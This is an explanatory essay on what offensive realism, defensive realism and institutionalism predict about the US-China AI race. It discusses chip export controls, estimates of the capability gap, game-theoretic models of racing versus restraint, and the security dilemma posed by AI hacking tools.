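# What rival theories of international relations predict about the US-China AI race

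## The AI race and the ideas the three theories share

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Companies do most of the building: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. The two governments influence the race through funding, trade rules and military programmes, and in September 2026 they agreed to talk about its dangers. Scholars of international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another, have long disagreed about why great powers compete and what might restrain them. Three of their theories (offensive realism, defensive realism and institutionalism) lead to different expectations about whether the race will escalate and whether the two countries can cooperate on safety during it. The three theories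 also share some basic ideas, and their disagreements are hard to follow without them.

A race in this sense need not be an arms race, in which two rivals build up their militaries unusually fast, each in response to the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for the whole competition because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, but accept that the race could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

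### What the two countries compete over, and who leads

Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026. The New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that both countries see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. It found that the clearest American lead was in chips, the specialised processors that supply the computing power ("compute") to train and run AI models. Washington has tried to preserve that lead with export controls, rules that ban the sale of chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it.

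The size of the US lead in AI models depends a good deal on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, in data through the end of 2025. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. By September, Western experts usually estimated the gap at around six months, according to Volz and Metz.

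Not everyone accepts that range. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But British and American government testers examined the same model that month and found a wide gap in hacking ability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in browser software to exploit. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while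 the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws. These were preliminary results from a small set of tests, but a defence ministry would probably care more about them than about a general ranking.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, and Business Today (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. These must be different measures, since Stanford's figure was already lower in March.

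A gap of 3 per cent between two models' scores can amount to several months of progress, as another comparison by Epoch AI illustrates. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those that anyone may download, many of them Chinese) have lagged the best closed ones by eight points on its index. The top models at the end of 2025 scored a little over 150, so eight points is a gap of about 5 per cent, which corresponds to four months of progress. Months are the better unit for a race, and a fair reading for late 2026 is that the United States leads by roughly half a year in released, general-purpose models. The lead is wider in hacking and in chips, while one or two rankings show a much smaller one.

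On other measures, China is ahead or the picture is mixed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, figures that exclude state money. It also reports that China accounts for 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2 per cent of its AI publications, installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, and leads in energy infrastructure, which matters because data centres need so much electricity. Migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent.

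The two countries may not be pursuing the same goal. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Chan said they want a tool that will "turbocharge" manufacturing, health care, research and public services. A national programme called "AI Plus" exists to spread AI through those sectors. Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack.

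### Anarchy and the problem of intentions

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises, rather than chaos. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a policy of cooperation that rewards everyone if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Because states know this, they can end up worse off than necessary even when all of them would be content with the status quo.

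In the AI race, for example, Congress could pass a law making every American laboratory slow down, and Beijing could order the same in China, but no one has the authority to order both countries to slow down. This problem already affects the American debate about a domestic slowdown. In their December 2026 post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer favour having American companies slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. They most want to know how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if only the American side slowed down.

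Anarchy would matter less if each government could be sure of the other's intentions. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the case for an American crash project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rests on the assumption that rivals are racing to build it too. If Chan is right about Chinese aims, that assumption was wrong at least in the spring of 2026. An American planner could accept all of Chan's evidence and still worry, because a programme to put AI into factories also builds up chips, engineers and data centres that a later leader could use for other purposes. Jervis makes the general point that decision-makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Chinese planners have the same problem with Washington, where an election can replace the people who gave an assurance.

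### Relative gains and the security dilemma

Under these conditions a state may judge a profitable deal by its relative gains, meaning what it gets compared with its rival, rather than by what it gets in absolute terms. One example is distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the answers of another. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found Chinese developers using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chips they cannot buy (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Where the developer pays for access, the American company earns revenue and the Chinese one gets a better model, so both may gain in absolute terms. An official in Washington who focuses on relative gains sees a shrinking lead and may still want to stop the trade.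 An official in Beijing could reason the same way about letting American firms download the best Chinese models.

The security dilemma is a different problem, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe. It can arise even between states that want nothing from each other and mean no harm. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever the British intended. States seldom have a way to protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, as a householder can by putting bars on the windows.

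Hacking models create much the same problem as that fleet. Suppose the United States builds a model that finds flaws in software so that American banks and power companies can repair them. The same model can find flaws in the software of Chinese banks and power companies, and China can't be sure that nobody will use it that way. If China then builds its own model, the United States faces the same uncertainty, and both governments can describe every step they took as defensive. The severity of the dilemma varies from one technology to another.

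### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express this compactly. If each government can either race or hold back, each side faces four possible outcomes, each with a customary letter.

| Outcome for one side | Letter | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | T | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | R | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | P | 1 | 1 |
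| It holds back alone | S | 0 | 0 |

The numbers only express preferences. Nobody has measured them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If the rival holds back, racing brings a payoff of 5 and restraint 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and restraint 0. Two governments that reason correctly therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help in a single round, since a government certain of its rival's restraint would have the most to gain by racing.

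The stag hunt, based on Rousseau's story of hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a stag, swaps the ranking of the two best outcomes. Each side now prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. If *p* is one government's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, restraint is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. A larger penalty for holding back alone would raise this threshold, and two governments that both wanted restraint could still race out of fear.

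A government that cared only about relative gains would judge each outcome by the difference between its own score and its rival's. That difference is zero whether both hold back or both race, so the government would see no benefit in mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would lead by 5 if it raced alone and trail by 5 if it held back alone.

Officials do sometimes rank outcomes this way. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered Britain building alone (T), Russia building alone (S) and both building (P), which would waste money but leave Britain no worse off. He concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility of neither country building (R).

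Which game fits AI is disputed, and public statements do not settle the question. Both governments were voicing concern about the risks of AI in September 2026, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war. Such worries are reasons to rank R above P, but both games already do that. The games differ in whether a government prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and governments have little reason to be candid about that.

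### Why all three theories expect some competition

A structural theory explains what states do by their position in the international system, above all by anarchy and the distribution of power, rather than by who governs them. MIT's *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025), a set of course notes, traces the approach to Kenneth Waltz, who set aside explanations based on the character of leaders or the type of government. Waltz argued that war and peace had kept alternating while leaders and governments changed, so the cause had to be something that stayed the same. The system shapes states because they learn what others will punish, and because those that neglect their survival tend not to survive.

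A theory built like this predicts tendencies. It could suggest that Washington would sooner or later restrict chip sales to a rising rival, but it could not have predicted the year, which depended on elections, officials and companies that the theory deliberately leaves out. If the rivalry had faded when a new president took office, that would have counted against structural theories. John Culver, a former CIA analyst writing in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (2024), by Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, notes that it persisted through the otherwise contrasting Trump and Biden administrations. This supports structural theories only mildly, since the evidence comes from one country over a short period.

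In the same volume, the Harvard scholar Stephen Walt explains why every realist theory predicts mutual suspicion between the two strongest states. No other country could do either of them as much harm, and each has to guess at its rival's plans. Institutionalists give more weight to rules, but the rules they study exist because states are tempted to cheat, so they also start from competition. The existence of an AI race therefore doesn't support one theory over another. The theories differ on how hard the two countries will compete and what could make them stop.

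Offensive realists hold that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because only dominance makes them safe. They expect the US and China to compete intensely for the lead in AI and to try to hold each other back.

Defensive realists hold that states seek security, and that aggressive attempts to gain power often make them less safe because other states arm or form alliances in response. They expect a rivalry that prudent governments can limit.

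Institutionalists, also called neoliberal institutionalists, hold that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate under anarchy. They expect Washington and Beijing to keep competing but also to reach limited agreements where each can see whether the other complies.

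## Why offensive realism expects a race for dominance

The fullest statement of offensive realism is *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), by the political scientist John Mearsheimer. He wanted to explain why powerful states keep seeking more power even when they already seem safe. Hans Morgenthau, the dominant realist of an earlier generation, had attributed this to a human urge to dominate others. Mearsheimer agreed that states behave this way but thought that anarchy could make them do so even if they wanted only to survive.

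### From five assumptions to the pursuit of power

Mearsheimer listed the assumptions behind the theory in an interview with Booth, Wheeler and Williams (2006), *Conversations in International Relations*:

1. The international system is anarchic.
2. All great powers have some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. States seek to survive.
5. Great powers are rational and act strategically.

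Nothing in the list makes states aggressive. Mearsheimer says that great powers would have to compete even if they were all content with the world as it is.

Mearsheimer argues that great powers fear each other because other states can hurt them, their intentions are uncertain, and no higher authority can offer protection. He thinks this fear persists because no state can have purely defensive means. MIT's course notes quote his line that "for every neck, there are two hands to choke it". Since misjudging another state's intentions could be fatal, prudent leaders assume the worst.

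A state in that position has to rely on its own strength relative to possible attackers. Mearsheimer sees no amount of power at which it can safely stop, as Snyder (2002) explains in *Mearsheimer's World*, a largely admiring review of the book. Leaders can hardly estimate how much power they need today, and an amount that is enough now may fall short later. In his view, the safest course for a state is therefore to become a hegemon, the only great power in its system, as soon as the opportunity arises.

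Dominating the whole world is close to impossible, because armies struggle to cross oceans and land on defended shores. Mearsheimer allows one exception, for a state with such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Otherwise the most a great power can hope for is to dominate its own region, and the United States is the only one in modern history to have done so.

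A regional hegemon still has to worry about rivals in other regions. In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer (2021) explains that a state dominating Asia or Europe might grow powerful enough to roam into the Western Hemisphere, and would make it harder for Washington to project power abroad. The United States, itself a regional hegemon, therefore tries to stop any other state from becoming one.

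Mearsheimer told Booth and colleagues why he thinks even two contented powers could not escape this competition by reassuring each other. A state can easily lie about its intentions. Building only defensive weapons would be more convincing, but he considers it almost impossible to tell them from offensive ones. Late in the Cold War, some European experts wanted NATO to deploy forces with little mobility, to show that it had no plans to attack. Such forces could not have withstood a Soviet offensive either, and NATO never seriously pursued the idea. Even a believable signal would not bind a rival's future leaders, and a state that held back because of it would forgo power it might later need.

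In offensive realism, great powers expand when they stand to gain more than they lose, and otherwise wait for a better moment. Mearsheimer himself opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 because he thought the United States could not win without sacrificing too much and could easily contain Saddam Hussein.

### China, and what Mearsheimer has said about AI

In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer judges both countries by the same standard. China wants to dominate Asia and become the leading producer of advanced technologies, and he thinks a powerful state would be foolish not to try. The United States wants to stop China for the same reasons it opposed imperial Germany, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union. He expects a democratic China would behave the same way.

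Mearsheimer argues that the United States was wrong to help China grow after the Cold War, when China's income per head was one seventy-fifth of the American level. He says Washington should have imposed harsher trade terms, strictly controlled exports of sophisticated technology, and invested heavily in research to stay ahead. It should have accepted some economic loss, because the much smaller Chinese economy would have lost far more. He thinks export controls would have worked especially well in the 1990s and early 2000s, when Chinese companies were mainly copying Western technology. By 2021 he considered it too late to do much about China's rise. His article therefore supports the principle behind today's chip controls, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they can achieve much against a country that now innovates on its own.

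Mearsheimer discussed AI in an October 2024 interview with the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. In *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) report his view that AI would not end the tragedy of great power politics, because it does not provide the "night watchman" that states lack. He accepted that AI could strongly influence how states compete for security, as nuclear weapons had. But he pointed out that the United States and Japan competed before nuclear weapons existed, and that the United States and China compete now.

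The nuclear comparison is good evidence that rivalry can survive a new technology, but weaker evidence that the technology changes nothing important. By Mearsheimer's own account, fear of nuclear escalation made a superpower war in Europe very unlikely, so a weapon can change what a rational state does even if anarchy remains. AI could also matter more to his theory than he suggested in the interview. If it allowed one country to disable the other's nuclear forces, that country would have the kind of superiority that he treats as the only route to global hegemony.

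Mearsheimer has not moderated his view since then. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), his article in the journal International Security, covers great-power competition since 1800 and looks fifty years ahead. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, he calls competition "hardwired into the international system" and thinks at least one major US-China crisis is likely in those fifty years.

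Mearsheimer seems to have lowered his estimate of China's prospects. In 2021 he calculated that China would be 1.8 times as wealthy as the United States by 2050 if it reached half the American income per head. He now expects that China will not have overtaken the United States by 2076, because its population is shrinking and ageing while the United States can take in immigrants. That forecast assumes that a country's power depends heavily on its population. An AI system that could do much of a country's work would reduce that dependence and greatly benefit a country short of workers, so on Mearsheimer's premises Beijing has a strong reason to want the technology.

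### What follows for technology, weapons and agreements

AI can strengthen a country's armed forces directly, and it can add to the country's wealth, which Mearsheimer regards as a main building block of military power. Offensive realists should therefore expect the leading country to keep the best chips, chipmaking tools and models away from its rival, and to accept lost sales as long as the rival loses more. They should also expect it to keep competing after it has a comfortable lead, because "the appetite for power does not decline once states have a lot of it", a phrase Snyder quotes from Mearsheimer's book.

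Under offensive realism, China, as the challenger, should go all out to catch up. China cannot count on chips that a rival may cut off, since nobody could enforce a promise to keep supplying them. It should acquire what it can from abroad while building its own industry, and use any control it has over supplies the United States needs. Kyle Chan has testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. This contradicts the theory only if those policymakers believe AGI would bring decisive power. If they doubt that, they can put their money into factories and robots and still be maximising China's power as they see it.

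The theory implies that neither side will regard its military AI as good enough. It predicts that each will use AI in weapons, intelligence work and hacking wherever this promises an advantage, and will pause only for lack of money or opportunity. The five assumptions do not determine the pace, so a steady competition lasting decades would fit Mearsheimer's argument as well as an arms race would. They also do not make war certain, though he considers it more likely than it was between the United States and the Soviet Union. He argues that a fight over Taiwan or the South China Sea could stay limited, which makes it easier to contemplate.

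Agreements on AI safety should be possible where neither side would lose power. Mearsheimer, a well-known critic of international institutions, accepts that Washington and Beijing could agree on "rules of the road", such as procedures to avoid incidents at sea. A hotline for AI accidents would be a close equivalent. A ceiling on the compute used to train models would be harder to agree on. The United States might like a ceiling that froze the present gap, but China would refuse it, and the positions would be reversed if the ceiling let China catch up. If the two governments signed such a deal, each should be expected to drop it once it stood in the way of an important advantage.

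Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wrote in June that there was little sign of an agreement on AI arms control. This fits offensive realism but is only weak evidence for it, because any theory of cautious, competing states could explain a few years without a treaty. The talks on AI that followed are also compatible with the theory, since meeting doesn't require either state to give up chips or weapons. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, reported in November that Trump and Xi were expected to continue the talks in Shenzhen. Offensive realists would find it much harder to explain a burdensome limit that both sides kept for years.

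Offensive realism leaves one opening for deeper cooperation because it holds that states want power in order to survive. If both governments came to believe that an uncontrollable AI system might destroy them, racing for relative power would no longer clearly serve survival. Each would still fear that the other was cheating, and Mearsheimer's argument offers little help with that problem. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, similarly criticizes his work in general for setting limits on what states can do while giving policymakers little guidance on handling the consequences.

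### Whether seeking dominance makes a state safer

Most realists would accept the five assumptions, including Kenneth Waltz, whom Mearsheimer treats as his main opponent. Snyder is puzzled that the two reach such different conclusions from them. He explains the difference by arguing that Mearsheimer relies on an unstated sixth assumption, that great powers value security very highly. If each extra unit of security is worth less than the one before, as with most goods, a state that is already fairly safe will prefer to spend its money on something else well before it becomes a hegemon. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, goes further and argues that the theory works only if leaders put an absolute value on national survival. Governments also pay for pensions and schools, which suggests that their leaders do not.

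Kirshner (2023), in *Addressing the China Challenge*, accepts that a hegemon is safer than other states but denies that trying to become one makes a state safer. Of the five countries that have bid for regional hegemony in modern times, four ended in ruin. The exception was the United States, which had weak neighbours and an ocean on either side. China has strong neighbours, some of them with nuclear weapons, and is already extremely hard to conquer. Kirshner concludes that an aggressive bid for hegemony is one of the few things that could endanger China's survival.

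A little arithmetic shows how demanding Mearsheimer's position is. Let *s* be a great power's chance of surviving if it makes no bid, *w* the chance that a bid succeeds, and *f* the chance of surviving a failed bid. If a hegemon is certain to survive, bidding makes a state safer only when

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *f* > *s*.

One in five past bids succeeded, so *w*, the chance of success, is 0.2. If failure means destruction, *f*, the chance of surviving a failed bid, is zero. A bid then makes sense only for a state with less than a 20 per cent chance of surviving without one, and no nuclear-armed great power's chances are that low.

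Mearsheimer answered this charge long before Kirshner made it. According to Snyder, he holds that states such as Nazi Germany took a calculated risk that happened to fail, since they came close to winning and the coalitions that beat them were difficult to put together. This is a fair warning against judging a decision by its result. But his argument only shows that *w* was higher than the record suggests, perhaps 0.4 or 0.5, and even then a reasonably secure state would be better off not bidding.

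Kirshner also argues that American survival is not at stake. Mearsheimer describes attacking a great power's territory across an ocean as suicidal, so a China that dominated Asia could hardly conquer the United States. Mearsheimer and Joshua Byun are preparing a book-length reply, *The Two-Leviathan Problem*. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), they argue that even a distant rival hegemon poses a unique and existential threat to American interests. This contradicts Kirshner, but they still have to reconcile it with Mearsheimer's own view of how well oceans protect a great power.

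Kirshner's objection is weaker against a race for AI than against a war for territory. A country that spends heavily on AI and comes second loses money and influence but keeps its army and its nuclear weapons, so *f* is almost as high as *s*. Suppose that a country has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if it stays out of the race and a 94 per cent chance if it races and loses, and assume that winning would make it completely safe. With a one-in-five chance of winning, racing gives it a 95.2 per cent chance of surviving, slightly better than staying out. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a frightened rival attacks before the race ends or that the AI itself causes a disaster, either of which would lower *f*. Still, a government could reject a war over Taiwan as far too risky and reasonably decide to race on AI.

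The theory may also explain too much. Germany was peaceful between 1871 and 1900, and Mearsheimer says it was waiting until it was strong enough to expand. Snyder objects that one could explain away any state's restraint this way. Mearsheimer does sometimes name a result that would count against him. He told the Global Times that good relations with a China that rose peacefully would prove him wrong, though he gave no date by which to judge.

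### A leader that sells chips to its rival

Waltz leaves room for foolish policies, which he assigns to a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer cannot do this because he assumes that great powers are rational. He told Booth and colleagues that any strategically foolish act by a state "counts as a clear contradiction of my theory". Washington has restricted the sale of AI chips to China, but it has also let American companies sell some advanced ones there, which on the face of it a state that wants to maximise its lead should not do.

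The theory could still hold if China forced the United States to retreat. Mearsheimer (2026), in *John Mearsheimer on Iran and Trump's Trip to China*, says that Trump began his second term with high tariffs on China and backed off when Beijing reminded him how heavily the United States depends on Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. If Washington allowed chip sales partly to secure those metals, the sales could be a rational concession, and they should stop once it has other suppliers.

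Officials might also calculate that selling chips slightly behind the best keeps Chinese developers dependent and takes customers from Chinese chipmakers. Such sales would fit the theory if they hurt China's chip industry more than they helped its AI companies.

"We are leading China by a lot," Trump says in a clip that opens an episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). A president who allowed chip sales to China because that lead felt comfortable would be doing what Mearsheimer says great powers don't do. Sales that came about because a chip company wanted the revenue would be just as hard for offensive realism to explain, because the theory leaves out domestic politics. That omission is particularly risky in AI, where private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*.

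Chip sales may be hard for offensive realism to explain, and so is earlier American policy toward China. For roughly a quarter of a century after the Cold War, four American administrations helped China grow richer, which Mearsheimer calls perhaps the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. He blames liberal ideas and notes that American business lobbied hard for the policy. He could reply that the United States had no great-power rival at the time and could risk a mistake, but his theory predicts that a hegemon will try to prevent such a rival from emerging. In the interview with Booth and colleagues, he allowed for a few anomalies, though not in a handful of prominent cases, and it is hard to think of a more prominent case than this one. Offensive realism may therefore be more reliable as advice to Washington than as a forecast of its behavior.

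### The theory's reception in China

Mearsheimer wants the United States to contain China, but he is popular in China. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists honorary professorships at three Chinese universities, and *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* has appeared in Chinese. His lectures at Tsinghua and Renmin universities in October 2024 drew large audiences. He told the *Global Times* that many Americans had considered him a dinosaur during the 1990s and 2000s, while Chinese thinkers were interested in great-power politics.

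*John Mearsheimer in China* (2024), a commentary by Yao Bowen of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, attributes Mearsheimer's popularity in China partly to history. Foreign invasions during the "Century of Humiliation" left many Chinese sceptical of international cooperation, and Mearsheimer openly says that the United States wants to hold China back. Yao adds that the government tacitly encourages his popularity because this message suits it. Some Chinese critics see his popularity as a sign of dependence on Western theories when China is trying to develop its own.

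Kirshner reports that Mearsheimer's theory has wide currency in Beijing, which makes it harder to test. If Chinese officials race for AI because they have learned from Mearsheimer that the United States will never accept a strong China, their conduct will match his predictions, but the cause will be a belief about anarchy rather than anarchy itself. However, full lecture halls are only weak evidence of what officials believe, and Beijing has an obvious reason to promote his argument that the United States will try to contain China while leaving out his argument that China will try to dominate Asia.

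## Why defensive realism expects rivalry that can be moderated

Defensive realists agree with Mearsheimer that anarchy makes great powers wary of one another, but disagree about what a wary state should want. Kenneth Waltz held that states seek power mainly as a means to safety. Stephen Walt, in the volume by Chivvis and colleagues, cites Waltz's view that when the stakes are highest, states care more about security than about power. Waltz expected sensible leaders to seek an appropriate amount of power, because having too little or too much is risky.

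By this reasoning, a lead in AI can be large enough to make the leader less secure. A six-month lead might give American companies time to repair their software before Chinese models could attack it. But if a larger lead seemed likely to let the United States disable China's defences altogether, Beijing would have a reason to take drastic action before that happened.

Waltz's claim doesn't specify how much power is enough. Charles Glaser, another defensive realist, thinks that depends partly on how hard a country is to attack. A feature on his theory in GW Research (2012), a university magazine, calls it "a grave mistake" to consider power alone, since distance, water and nuclear weapons can protect a state from a much richer enemy. Robert Jervis had already included this idea in his 1978 article on the security dilemma.

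### Jervis's two variables

Jervis asked when one state's gain in security most reduces another's. His first variable is the offence-defence balance, which is whether technology and geography make it easier to attack or to defend. The balance affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and it affects crises by changing how much a state gains from striking first.

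Whether a build-up levels off or keeps growing depends on how much it costs to offset a rival's spending. Take a hypothetical case in which 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar a rival adds to its forces. If one country adds $100 billion, the other restores its safety with $50 billion, the first responds with $25 billion, and the build-up levels off at a total of $200 billion. If it instead takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, the additions grow from $100 billion to $120 billion, then to $144 billion, and keep growing until one country runs out of money.

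The other variable is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell defensive uses of a capability from offensive ones. Jervis thought a defensive advantage could only ease the security dilemma, but a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons would nearly abolish it. Peaceful states could recognise each other by the defensive weapons they bought, and an aggressor would give warning by buying offensive ones.

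Diplomats between the world wars argued over whether anyone could draw such a line. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there were clear cases on both sides even if nobody could draw a fine line between them. Jervis largely agreed with Simon. Fortifications can't be used to invade, for example, while weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

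The point about surprise applies to AI. A model that finds software flaws is ambiguous, since both attackers and defenders need one. A secret stock of flaws is much less ambiguous, because attackers can use a flaw to break in only until the other side learns of it and repairs it.

### Four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds. AI is many technologies, so the United States and China could be in several of these worlds at once. The examples below are illustrations, and the placement of real military systems is disputed.

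| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: models that find software flaws faster than engineers can repair them | A milder security dilemma: AI-guided drones that make a coast hard to invade |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible: AI that tracks missile submarines | Doubly stable: AI that proves a country's own software free of certain flaws |

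As an example of the doubly dangerous world, suppose each country's AI models can find flaws in a power grid's software within hours, while utilities take weeks to install repairs. Neither government learns much about the other's intentions from seeing it build such a model. Each also knows that the flaws it has found will become useless once the other side repairs them, so waiting in a crisis could mean losing the chance to use them. Jervis expects even contented states to behave like aggressors under these conditions.

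Drones could produce the milder dilemma. If cheap sea drones can sink landing ships, each country can defend its own coast with fewer weapons than its rival has. A build-up would still cause some alarm, because the same drones could escort an invasion fleet, much as Egypt's air defences covered its attack on Israel in 1973. But the other side could respond slowly and with a smaller build-up. Jervis thought most periods of history had looked roughly like this.

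Submarines illustrate the world in which attack is easy but recognisable. Nuclear powers hide missiles at sea so that they can retaliate after any attack. Jervis considered what would happen if those submarines became easy to find, which AI might make possible by sifting huge amounts of sonar data. Missile submarines are of little use for hunting one another, so a country could show restraint by not building a tracking system. It might build one anyway, because a government that knows it would never attack tends to assume that its rival knows this too. Navies also track submarines to protect shipping, so a tracking system would not be clear evidence of an intent to attack.

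In the doubly stable world, AI might prove mathematically that a bank's software has no flaws of a certain kind. The proof would not help anyone break into a different bank. If such protection were also cheap enough for defenders to stay ahead of attackers, both countries could adopt it without alarming each other, and a government that kept building attack tools would reveal its aggressive aims.

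Before the First World War, European leaders thought attack had a big advantage and behaved as if they lived in Jervis's doubly dangerous world. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Two governments that wrongly believed an AI first strike would be decisive could also behave as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world.

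### When restraint is safer, and how to signal it

In *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95), Glaser argued that anarchy does not by itself favour competition, because states can also protect themselves through restraint. He pointed out that racing is dangerous, as is the cheating on agreements that other realists had stressed. A state may lose the race, or win and face a rival that has become frightened enough to attack. Restraint becomes safer when a state could detect cheating in time to respond, when it might well lose a race, or when racing would give both sides weapons that reward striking first.

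Glaser's argument also weakens the case for judging everything by relative gains. If China's power grid becomes harder to hack, the United States may also be safer, because a Chinese government that doesn't fear a sudden blackout has less reason to strike early in a crisis.

How much restraint is wise depends on the rival's motives. Glaser distinguishes security seekers from greedy states, which want to expand even when they are safe. Both will say that they are peaceful. A costly signal is an action that a security seeker would be willing to take but a greedy state would not, because it would have to give up too much. For example, a state could accept limits on offensive weapons, switch to defensive ones without waiting for an agreement, or cut its forces below the level it thinks it needs.

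Let *B* be what a state gains if its rival responds with restraint, *c* the cost of the signal to a security seeker, and *g* its cost to a greedy state. The signal separates the two only if

*c* < *B* < *g*.

If *B* is larger than both costs, a greedy state will send the signal too. If it is smaller than both, nobody will.

Either country could signal that it wants only security by reporting software flaws it finds with AI. Suppose the United States uses its best hacking model to search the operating systems and network equipment that both countries use, and reports every flaw to the manufacturers so that all their customers get the repair. If the United States wants only security, it loses some chances to spy but protects its own banks and hospitals, so its net loss, *c*, might be 2. If it is planning an attack, it also gives up flaws it could have used in that attack, so its loss, *g*,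 might be 8. If Chinese restraint in return is worth 5 in either case, only a security-seeking United States would report the flaws.

Actual governments are harder to read, so a signal can only change the odds. Suppose Beijing first thinks Washington is equally likely to be greedy or to seek security, and believes that 80 per cent of security seekers, but only 20 per cent of greedy states, would report their flaws in this way. If Washington reports its flaws, Beijing's estimate that Washington seeks security should rise from 50 to 80 per cent. That could justify Beijing reporting its own flaws in return, but hardly dismantling its defences.

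Beijing would also have to judge whether Washington was reporting every flaw it found. It could check by searching the same software with its own model. If it found 40 flaws and Washington had already reported 36 of them, Washington would probably be reporting most of what it found. But a greedy United States could hold back the few flaws that only its own models could find. This loophole could be large, given how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking.

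### Walt on the United States and China

Walt bases his case for moderation on the premise that neither country could conquer the other, wreck its economy or topple its government, so they will have to coexist. An AI system powerful enough to disable a nuclear arsenal would undermine that premise. His case therefore depends heavily on how large an advantage the winner of the AI race would gain.

He also doubts that China could dominate Asia. In The International Security Podcast's *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), he says earlier bids for regional hegemony failed because other states formed coalitions to stop them and because nationalism made conquered peoples hard to rule. The United States succeeded partly because it rose slowly and worked to reassure European governments about its aims.

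Walt therefore advises Washington to help Asian countries balance against China without threatening China more than necessary. In the volume by Chivvis and colleagues, he describes forces that could stop an attack by China on its neighbours without needing to strike Chinese territory. He also describes arms control that reduces the incentive to strike first, including in cyberspace. On the podcast he warned against trying to end Communist Party rule, because Beijing might start a preventive war if it believed this was the American goal.

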